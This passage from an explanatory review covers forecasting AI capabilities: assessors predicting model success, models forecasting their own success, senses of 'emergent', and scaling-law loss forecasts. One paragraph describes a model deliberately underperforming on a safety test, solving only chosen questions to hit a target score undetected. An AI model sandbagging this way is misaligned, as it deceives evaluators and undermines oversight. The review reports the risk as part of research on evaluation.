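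To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with the performance of eight models, giving wrong answers different weights. If a wrong answer counts α times as much as a right one, using the model is worthwhile only when the user's confidence is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when the two count equally and 99% when a wrong answer counts 99 times as much. At 50%, people's expectations matched GPT-4's performance best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. At 99%, all eight models scored low, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a small model. Those low scores are more striking than the gap of 0.013 between the two models. Because the gap is so small and the calculation used BERT in place of people, the result is only modest evidence that people trust stronger models too much when wrong answers matter much more than right ones.

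Pacchiardi and colleagues cite two other discouraging findings. In a 2024 forecasting game by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, players did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's successes. A 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people could not reliably judge whether a statement was true after reading a model's explanation of it.

People do much better at the narrower job of rating what a question demands, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science it takes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, had five people rate various questions this way. The raters agreed closely, averaging 0.83 on an index where 1 is complete agreement. So people may be able to say what makes a question hard even if they are bad at using this to forecast how a particular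 AI model will do. A separate statistical model can make that forecast from the ratings.

### Separate predictive models

An assessor is a separate predictor that learns from a record of a system's successes and failures to forecast the system's result on a new task. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a predictor that always forecast success with certainty had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.453, because 45.3% of attempts failed. Forecasting the overall success rate every time lowered the score to 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate lowered it to 0.176. An assessor that was also given the size, distance and position of the reward reached 0.154. Using every available feature of the task improved this only to 0.148.

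Brier scores are hard to compare across systems. A predictor that always forecasts a system's average success rate scores 0.25 on a system that succeeds half the time but 0.09 on one that succeeds 90% of the time. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the ability to rank successes above failures, usually with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen success a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

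AUROC does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A predictor that gives a 99% chance of success to every attempt that succeeds and a 98% chance to every attempt that fails has a perfect AUROC, although its forecasts for the failures are far too high.

For *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 language models with 12 simple assessors each, making 492 pairs. The assessors had no access to the models' answers. Each one converted the text of a question into numbers, using one of four standard methods, and learned which numbers went with success on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Most assessors performed close to chance when predicting results on new MMLU-Pro questions. Only a few were noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7.

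The researchers then asked how many questions a user could safely give the model, which is a practical version of the validity envelope. With a tolerance of 20% errors, the best pairs did well, but this limit was easy to meet. The best model got only 25% of the questions wrong, so a perfect assessor would have had to reject just 6% of them. At 5% errors, a perfect assessor could still have accepted 79% of questions, but the share that the real assessors could accept fell drastically, and at stricter limits it was close to zero. The results were even worse when the researchers applied the same assessors to BIG-Bench Hard, another collection of difficult tasks.

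These assessors worked from the text of the question, which can be a poor guide to difficulty because two questions with nearly the same words may need very different reasoning. The "general scales" project of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead describes each question by what it demands. It uses 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. A 19th rating records how hard the answer is to guess. For example, a puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. After people had checked a sample of the ratings, GPT-4o rated all 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

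Any model that attempts the questions gets an ability level on each scale, which is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has an ability level of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning. It got 90.5% of the questions right in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically require level 2. It got 13.3% right in the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, where questions often require level 4 or 5.

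The researchers made the forecasts with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They gave it the 19 ratings for each question and one language model's record of right and wrong answers. The study's preprint (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for 15 language models. The average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks the predictor had never seen, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Forecasting from a model's average accuracy alone gives an AUROC of 0.5, because every question gets the same forecast. The random forest's forecasts were also very well calibrated, with an average gap between forecast and observed success rates of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

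The ratings were most useful on unfamiliar material. A language model trained to forecast success from the full text of the question also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones. A random forest using a numerical summary of the words fell from 0.81 to 0.74. Both did much worse on new benchmarks.

The scales account for only part of the difference between 0.84 and *PredictaBoard*'s 0.7. The summary of the words got 0.81 in the general-scales study, while similar methods were close to guessing in *PredictaBoard*. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. A collection that mixes date arithmetic with graduate chemistry contains many pairs that are easy to rank because one question is obviously harder. A fair comparison uses the same questions for each predictor, and there the scales have a smaller but still real advantage.

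The drop to 0.75 is also uneven. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason at length before answering, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection has too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail, and too little variety to cover all combinations of demands. They expect better coverage to close the gap but have not shown this. The models they tested go up to OpenAI's o1, and reasoning models have since become standard, so this weakness may matter more now. The questions also include few tasks that require a long series of actions, as a refund agent's work does.

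### Models that forecast their own success

If a language model could reliably predict its own failures, a shop could send the requests it would probably fail on to a person, without training a separate predictor.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. For models that could reason before answering, the researchers switched this off so that a model could not solve the task while estimating its chances. Every model was overconfident, meaning its average forecast was higher than its success rate. Most were still better than chance at ranking the tasks they could solve above those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in Anthropic's Claude family, where more capable models were less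 overconfident and ranked tasks more accurately.

A second experiment tested whether models would learn from failure. A model received nine job offers in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and it could see how its earlier jobs had gone. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do half of them. On average, a model that accepted every offer would earn nothing, while one that perfectly predicted its own success would earn 50 cents per offer.

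GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident, kept accepting too many offers and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting roughly half of the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose. It had not become better at ranking the tasks, but it had become more selective, so the offers it turned down were more often ones it would have failed. All the models chose roughly rationally given their own forecasts, but those forecasts were inaccurate. Several models, including GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, partly made up for this by becoming more cautious.

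Models do not necessarily get better at predicting their own success as they work through a task. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 software repairs, asking them after every action to forecast whether they would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs they would eventually complete, but it also rose slowly on those they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

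Better self-prediction would also bring risks. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a model that deliberately underperforms on a safety test to appear less capable. Suppose its target is 50 out of 100, and it seriously attempts only the 50 questions it predicts it will get right. If it solves only 35 of them, it will score 35, and an examiner might notice that the result is too low. A model with accurate forecasts could hit its target.

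Asking a model how well it will do on a whole type of task does not work well either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) studies tasks in which a model estimates probabilities, such as risk scores for individuals. When models rated their own skill from a description of the task, their ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of success. Success also varied greatly between tasks built from the same dataset, so a good result on one task was weak evidence of success on the others.

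*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over whether models have special access to facts about themselves. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found that they predicted themselves better than other models trained to predict them did. They concluded that the models were using privileged access to their own workings. Siyuan Song and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, which is that a model is better at predicting models similar to it, and it is most similar to itself. Once they accounted for similarity, they found no further advantage for a model predicting itself.

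For someone who has to forecast a system's behaviour, it is more useful to compare the system with an outside predictor that has the same information. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) makes this comparison for propensities. Models forecast how often they would show certain behaviours, and the researchers measured the correlation between forecasts and results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.04 when models had only a general description of the behaviour, 0.19 when they had a record of their past behaviour, and 0.24 when they had the exact test questions. Even 0.24 was less than a third of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the measurements.

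The researchers then gave the same records to another model, Claude Sonnet 4. Its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the models' forecasts about themselves. The difference is modest, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.19. Models also did no better with their own records than with other models' records. The results are clearest for tests with a single question and answer, because in the longer agent tests the models had only the starting situation. A shop that wants to know how often its agent will misbehave should therefore keep good records and give them to a separate predictor, since asking the agent will probably add very little.

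## What "emergent" means and what it implies about prediction

A predictor that learns from a system's record has no record of an ability that no model has yet shown. When a larger model turns out to have such an ability, researchers usually call it "emergent". The word has at least five senses in research on AI and complex systems, and none of them implies that nobody could have forecast the ability, although many writers use the word as if it meant "unpredictable".

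### Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This is now the most common definition in research on language models. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea from physics to sociology, counts more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper.

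The standard example is GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, from about 1% accuracy at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. In the test, from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the model adds two whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999.

A random guess would be right at most once in 1,000 tries, so 8% is far above chance. Wei and colleagues therefore date the ability to the 13-billion-parameter version, although most retellings stress the jump to 80%. The definition doesn't specify how well a model must do for an ability to count as present. If the threshold were 99% accuracy, no version of GPT-3 would count as having learned three-digit addition.

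As worded, the definition doesn't require a jump either. Suppose four models of increasing size score 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The smallest lacks the ability and the largest has it, but the scores rise steadily enough to forecast the next one. Wei and colleagues exclude such cases elsewhere in the paper, where they say that performance on emergent abilities stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it.

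The size at which an ability appears also varies between families of models. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 was still near chance with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain the gap. "Emergent at 175 billion parameters" therefore describes an ability in one family of models, trained in one way.

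Even within a family, luck may decide whether a particular model has the ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, with different random starting points. Near the critical size, the models split into those that had learned the task and those that had not. The share that learned it rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success rises steadily.

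### From "absent" to "unpredictable"

Wei and colleagues infer that if smaller models lack an ability, nobody can predict it by simply extrapolating their performance. This is correct when the smaller models all score at chance. Suppose every model up to 6 billion parameters does. Their scores would be the same whether the ability will appear at 13 billion parameters, at 500 billion or never, so nobody can tell from those scores alone which will happen.

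The first signs of improvement don't help much in forecasting a larger model's score. GPT-3 scored 1% at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion. A straight line through those scores, with parameters on a logarithmic scale, gives 32% at 175 billion. Another reasonable assumption, that the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor each time the model doubles in size, gives 99%. Both curves fit the two known scores perfectly, but the actual score at 175 billion was 80%.

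People can also conclude that an approach has failed when scores stay flat as models grow. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and suggested a different design. PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

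But the inference applies only to forecasters who extrapolate the same score. They could instead look at easier versions of the task. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got about half of two-digit additions right, which was a reason to expect progress on three digits. Forecasters could also measure the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, even when it gets the answer wrong. Wei and colleagues did this for six emergent tasks and found improvement in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They caution that this did not enable them to predict the size at which accuracy would rise, so it is only a hint that better forecasts are possible.

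*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* measures unpredictability relative to a chosen family of predictors. Wei and colleagues' inference shows that predictors who see only the smaller models' scores on the task will do badly, but not how well a larger family would do with access to other tasks, other measurements or a theory of how models learn.

Writers often drop this restriction. The abstract of Wei and colleagues' own paper calls emergent abilities "an unpredictable phenomenon", and *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) cites the paper in support of the claim that it is largely impossible to predict when models will gain specific skills. Its best evidence is historical. Researchers apparently discovered that GPT-3 could learn practical tasks from a few examples in the prompt only after they had trained it, and they discovered its capacity for step-by-step reasoning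 several months after its public release. These cases show that people did not foresee the abilities, which is weaker than showing that they could not have. (Researchers also dispute whether some of the jumps are artefacts of scoring, but the inference has the same limit either way.)

### Below a threshold of loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) defines emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

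In one study, researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of tasks throughout training. On eight sets, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the model's loss fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes scored about the same when their loss was the same.

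If L is the loss and η (eta) is the threshold, performance above the level of guessing is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. To connect this to size, Du and colleagues use a known relationship between loss and the number of parameters N, for a fixed amount of training text:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from trained models. Suppose L∞ is 1.7, N₀ is 1 billion and α is 0.5. A model with 3 billion parameters then has a loss of 2.28 and performs at chance on a task with a threshold of 2.2. The loss reaches 2.2 at 4 billion parameters, and any larger model does better than chance. A plot of performance against size would show an ability appearing at 4 billion parameters.

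An ability that is emergent in this sense is unpredictable only while the threshold is unknown. Du and colleagues repeat Wei and colleagues' inference with loss in place of size, arguing that the ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from models whose loss is above the threshold. But once a developer knows the threshold, the problem is to forecast loss, which people do well. A developer might find the threshold cheaply by training a small model until it crosses it, and then forecast when a large model will.

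That method fails for the abilities that worry people most, because a small model may never reach the loss at which a frontier model first shows a new ability. Thresholds also don't transfer easily, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens. The figure of 2.2 is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's figures for its own code. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching loss but very different abilities after the kind of text changed.

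### Abilities nobody trained for

Some papers call an ability emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites examples of this usage in work on numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning. Wei and colleagues give the lack of explicit training as a second way in which their emergent abilities are unpredictable.

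But a developer's aims are a poor guide to what people can foresee. The only explicit goal of pretraining is to predict the next token, so on a strict reading even correct grammar is emergent, yet few people would be surprised that a model trained on billions of well-formed sentences can write one. Similarly, a refund agent may be able to apologize in Portuguese though nobody trained it to, but anyone who knew that its training text included Portuguese letters could have guessed this. Conversely, a developer may train an agent specifically to split refunds across two cards and still not know whether the training will work.

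It is also hard to verify that a model wasn't trained for a particular ability, because developers rarely disclose all their training text. A model that seems to have worked out a legal argument may have been trained on a very similar one.

### A simpler description of the whole

In physics and the study of complex systems, emergence usually concerns how people can describe a system. Krakauer and colleagues, who are affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, say that emergence requires at minimum a new and shorter description of a system that still predicts its behaviour. In their example, fluid dynamics predicts how a fluid flows from a few bulk properties, such as mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule.

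Those properties "screen off" the molecules, meaning that anyone who knows the bulk properties gains nothing for the forecast by learning the details as well. If M stands for the bulk properties and m for the details, then

P(next M | M, m) = P(next M | M)

Emergence in this sense makes prediction easier. Engineers can build a bridge without using quantum mechanics because the behaviour of steel and concrete follows simpler laws. This only helps people who have found the simpler description, though, and a system can have one that nobody knows about. Emergence in this sense also doesn't require anything to change abruptly.

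Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, and expect at least some of them to be present in any real case:

- Adding more parts produces a new organization that has a simpler description.
- A rapid change, such as freezing, produces such an organization.
- The system compresses information internally and uses the compressed version.
- It develops new basic elements for encoding regularities, like an alphabet.
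- What it learns on one task carries over to different ones.

For a language model, finding most of these signs means looking inside the network. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. If the model uses that representation to choose its moves, someone could predict them from the state of the board without tracking the network's weights. Another group concluded that the representation was closer to a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the representation caused the model's choices, so they treat OthelloGPT as a possible case of emergence. It would not count as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, because scale played no part in it.

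### Derivable only by simulation

The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a sense of "emergent" that sounds much closer to unpredictability. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the system's parts and the system's external conditions, including its starting state, but only by simulation. Simulating a system means applying its rules step by step and seeing what happens.

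Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off smaller patterns, then settles down after 1,103 steps. The only known way to find that out is to run the game. No method could predict for every starting pattern whether it will settle down, because some patterns act as computers, and no program can determine for every program whether it will stop.

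The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls systems like this "computationally irreducible", meaning that no calculation essentially simpler than the system's own process will give its behaviour. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, treats this as the same idea as weak emergence. Both depend on whether a shortcut exists, regardless of whether anyone has found it. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, although it would finish sooner. There is rarely a proof that no shortcut exists, and Bedau relies on the evidence that nobody has found one.

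As Bedau says, weakly emergent properties are predictable in principle. Anyone who knows the rules and all the relevant conditions can forecast the result with certainty by running a simulation, provided the simulation runs faster than the system itself. The properties count as weakly emergent because an exact forecast takes about as much work as letting the system run.

Rougher forecasts can take little computation. Bedau describes a version of the game, 3-3 Life, in which a living cell survives only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few small shapes that stay still or repeat. In another version, 2-2 Life, birth and survival both require exactly two living neighbours, and almost every pattern spreads as a disordered mass. Bedau calls the overall behaviour of both "very easy to predict", yet both are weakly emergent, because only a simulation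 can determine exactly which cells will be alive.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) applies Bedau's idea to neural networks. Researchers know the simple arithmetic each artificial neuron performs, but they cannot deduce from it what the whole network will be able to do. Havlík suggests that the only way to find out is to train the network, and concludes that forecasting its abilities beforehand is "very difficult and probably impossible". Havlík cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by one part in ten billion can affect the result as much as replacing every weight at random.

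That sensitivity is a good reason to doubt that anyone could forecast the exact network that training will produce. It doesn't show that abilities are unpredictable, because a forecast of an ability can leave out most of the details, as a forecast for 3-3 Life does. For example, pretraining loss falls smoothly with scale even though nobody can foresee the weights behind it. Researchers have to find out by experiment which abilities, if any, follow equally simple laws.

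Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that Bedau's definition is too broad, and that a weakly emergent property must also be compressible, meaning it has a description much shorter than a full list of its details. This requirement brings weak emergence closer to Krakauer and colleagues' sense of emergence. Under this definition, a property can be impossible to derive without a simulation and still follow a pattern that people can learn and use.

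### Boiling water, a calculator and a model that adds

An abrupt change can still be predictable, as boiling water shows. Someone heating water for the first time, who extrapolated from what happened between 20°C and 90°C, would expect liquid water at 110°C. Wei and colleagues' inference applies here, with temperature in place of size, since nothing boils at the lower temperatures. Yet people can now predict when water will boil because they have boiled it before. They also know how the boiling point depends on pressure, so they can predict that water will boil at about 90°C at an altitude of 3,000 metres.

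Developers have no such experience with an ability that no model has shown, and experience with one model may not carry over to the next. Krakauer and colleagues point out that temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model can refer to billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of text, or both.

A pocket calculator adds three-digit numbers perfectly, and anyone who knows arithmetic can predict that it will show 802 for 417 + 385 without simulating its transistors. It has the simpler description that Krakauer and colleagues look for, but they note that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because they were designed to work that way. A calculator can also go from useless to perfect in one step, when an engineer connects the last part of the adding circuit, and the engineer can predict that jump from the circuit diagram.

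GPT-3 is harder to classify. It gets three-digit additions right 80% of the time, so arithmetic predicts most of its answers, but not which sums it will get wrong or what it will answer instead. We also can't tell from the score alone whether the network contains a compact procedure for addition or a large collection of partial tricks.

| Sense of "emergent" | Boiling water | Pocket calculator | GPT-3 adding three-digit numbers |
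|---|---|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | Yes, if temperature replaces size | Only if a half-built circuit counts as a smaller model | Yes |
| Appears below a threshold of loss | Does not apply | Does not apply | Possible, but Du and colleagues did not test plain addition |
| Nobody trained for it | Yes, trivially | No, engineers designed it to add | Yes, if learning from sums in ordinary text doesn't count |
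| Simpler description predicts the whole | Yes | Yes, but by design | Unknown without looking inside the network |
| Derivable only by simulation | Probably, for the exact pattern of bubbles | No | Probably, for which sums it gets wrong |
| Can people forecast it? | Yes, from experience | Yes, from the design | Not from near-zero scores alone, but perhaps by other means |

### Whether to keep the word

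Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to stop calling abilities emergent merely because they are sudden or surprising. Their main objection is that this usage leaves out what makes emergence useful to science, which is a simpler description of the system. An accuracy curve cannot show that a network has reorganized itself internally. A program missing its last loop may do nothing useful until a programmer adds it, and nobody would call that sudden improvement emergent.

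They also think that training makes emergence harder to establish. In a gas or a crystal, complicated behaviour comes from many similar parts that follow simple rules. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model individually, using a huge amount of human knowledge. If the training text contains detailed instructions for a task, the model may have been "programmed" by reading them, and "learned" would describe the result better than "emergent". They accept that systems that learn or evolve can show emergence, as in the coordinated movement of a flock of birds, but in such cases they want evidence about the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

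One reply is that Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the word has many reasonable interpretations and chose a narrow one for their purpose. Bedau also doubts that there is a single, specific and useful everyday concept of emergence for a definition to match, and thinks different definitions can be useful for different problems.

Wei and colleagues' definition is also much easier to apply. An outside examiner can test models of several sizes without seeing their weights, while Krakauer and colleagues' standard requires access to the network and interpretability methods that are still immature. Berti and colleagues prefer the stricter standard, and say that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in the sense used in physics. But they also report that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against it, so a researcher who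 adopted it could currently say very little about whether those abilities are emergent.

Havlík defends the word "emergent" but not Wei and colleagues' definition of it. If developers had built only large models, nobody would know which abilities small ones lacked, so the definition would have nothing to apply to. The abilities would still exist and have causes. For Havlík, they are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and not to any single neuron. That reason is too weak by itself. In one of Bedau's examples, a circle has a shape and the points that make it up do not, but anyone who knows where the points are can easily work out that they form a circle. Havlík's case therefore also depends on the claim that nobody can derive a network's abilities from its neurons.

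Wei and colleagues' usage is probably too well established to disappear, and it identifies something developers need to know about. But readers tend to take "emergent" to mean "unpredictable". Reporting that three-digit addition was "near zero in every version of GPT-3 below 6 billion parameters" gives the same evidence and leaves open whether someone with better information could have forecast how larger models would perform.

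## Forecasting a model's capabilities before it is trained

When smaller models score near zero on a task, a developer planning a new model usually has other evidence to forecast from. The standard method is to estimate how low a pretraining loss the model will reach with the available computing power, then estimate how a model with that loss will score on the task. Loss forecasts have a good record as long as the training method stays the same, but score forecasts have a mixed record. Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from the models and how much from the way tasks are scored.

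### From computing power to loss

The formula that Du and colleagues use relates loss to the number of parameters N for a fixed amount of training text. When the number of tokens of text, D, can also change, the formula gains a term:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L∞ is now the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Researchers estimate it, along with A, B, α and β, by training small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, count six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training takes C = 6ND operations in total. For a fixed C, a larger model has to make do with less text. At the best compromise between size and text, the loss above L∞ is proportional to

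C^(−αβ/(α + β))

Suppose that α and β are both 0.4, that L∞ is 1.7, and that a model trained with 10²¹ operations has a loss of 2.70. The exponent is then −0.2, so a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the part of the loss above 1.7 by 0.63. The developer should expect a loss of 2.33 with 10²² operations, 2.10 with 10²³ and 1.95 with 10²⁴, with each tenfold increase lowering the loss by less than the previous one.

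The constants in the formula are hard to estimate. Pachocki admits in OpenAI's post that the company does not know L∞ for its own test code. Small errors in the exponent also matter more the further ahead a developer forecasts. If the true exponent in the example were −0.18, reaching a loss of 2.33 would take 13 times the original computing power instead of 10 times, a tolerable error. Reaching 1.95 would take about 2,150 times instead of 1,000, more than double the forecast.

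Forecasting is also difficult because the formula describes well-trained models, and small models are hard to train well. Before training, developers have to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could not find a usable curve. They got a rough curve with 64 combinations and an accurate one only with 256. Good hyperparameters are easier to find for larger models. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

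This sensitivity helps explain why developers made the expensive mistake of training GPT-3 and several other models on too little text for their size. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had concluded from their loss curves that developers with more computing power should increase parameters faster than text, and developers followed this advice. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how each group counted parameters and tuned its small models. Both groups had found smooth curves, so a smooth curve does not guarantee that the advice drawn from it is right.

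The formula also assumes that the training method will not change. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). A forecast based only on computing power would have underestimated these models. McCandlish said regulators would likewise miss some capable models if they looked only at those above 10²⁶ operations.

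### From loss to a score

To forecast a score, developers fit a curve to the losses and scores of models they have already trained. In the best case, according to Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, the score becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

score = a·e^(cL) + b

When c is 1, the score is a linear function of e^L, which researchers call perplexity. (OpenAI's "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.) Suppose a is −0.05 and b is 0.9 for some task. The models in the earlier example, with losses of 2.70, 2.33 and 2.10, would score 16%, 39% and 49%. After training those three, a developer could fit a line to their scores and forecast 55% for the model with a loss of 1.95 before training it.

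There is some reason to expect a stable relationship between loss and ability. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when they differ in size, design and how they split text into tokens. This result goes further than Du and colleagues' comparison of models of different sizes.

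But a developer who knows that two models with equal loss will have equal abilities still doesn't know what those abilities will be at a loss no model has reached. Someone has to train the first such model, or extend a curve, assuming it will keep its shape. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its losses, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart. That seems fair for the abilities Pachocki lists, though it is less fair for ordinary benchmarks, where forecasts sometimes work.

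### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Straight lines are little help if abilities jump. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A common scoring rule, exact match, gives credit only when every token is right. If an answer has five tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵:

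| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 |

The left column rises in equal steps, while the last step in the right column is about five times as large as the first. The effect is stronger for longer answers. For 50-token answers, a model with 95% accuracy per token gets 8% of answers fully right, and one with 99% accuracy gets 61%.

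Small tests exaggerate the jump further by hiding early progress. A model that gets each token right 20% of the time will get about three in 10,000 five-token answers right. On a 100-question test, it has a 97% chance of scoring zero, which is the score expected from a model that has learned nothing.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on arithmetic by GPT-3 models. They scored each answer by the number of changes needed to correct it, which gives partial credit, and found gradual improvement where exact-match scoring had shown a jump. By choosing strict scoring rules, they also made jumps appear in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

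If the argument is right for a given task, forecasters can make much more accurate forecasts by measuring accuracy per token. Suppose the first three rows of the table are three models, each ten times larger than the one before. Extending the exact-match scores in a straight line gives a forecast of 54% for the next model. Extending the accuracy per token and then raising it to the fifth power gives 77%, which is correct.

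Raising per-token accuracy to the fifth power gives the share of five-token answers that are fully correct only if errors on different tokens are independent. Often they aren't. A model that forgets to carry a digit, for example, may get several digits wrong at once. With 80% accuracy per token, the share of fully correct answers could be as high as 80% if the errors were all concentrated in the same answers, or as low as zero if every answer contained exactly one error. A forecaster therefore needs to check how errors cluster in real answers before relying on this calculation.

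The choice of scoring method does not explain every jump either. Du and colleagues rescored exam questions using two continuous measures with no cut-off between right and wrong: the probability the model gave the correct option, and the Brier score. Performance still stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a threshold.

Exact match matters to users who need the whole answer to be right, and for them a jump in it is a real jump in usefulness. A customer who is owed $417.85 and receives $471.85 has been sent the wrong amount, although a measure that counts changed digits would treat the two sums as nearly the same. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument still holds as a claim about forecasting, because a developer may still be able to predict such a jump from token-level measurements.

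### Models that learn a skill by luck

Berti and colleagues describe an experiment on counting and addition in which models of the same size differed only in their seed, a number that sets the random starting parameters and the order of the training text. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that many jumps in ability come from chance differences between seeds.

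In the addition task, the models trained on sums with up to 35 digits and split into two groups when tested on sums with 40 digits. In the counting task, scores for one seed jumped abruptly as the models grew, while scores for another seed with the same data and hyperparameters rose almost in a straight line.

For example, suppose that a developer can train models of five sizes, and that the chance of a model learning a skill is 10% at the smallest size, then 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Models that learn the skill score 90%, and the rest score 5%. The average score over many seeds would rise by 17 points with each step in size, from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a developer who trains only one model of each size would not see this steady rise, because every model scores either 90% or 5%. The scores would almost certainly contain a jump of 85 points, and there is a 41% chance that at least one model would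 lack the skill when the next smaller one has it.

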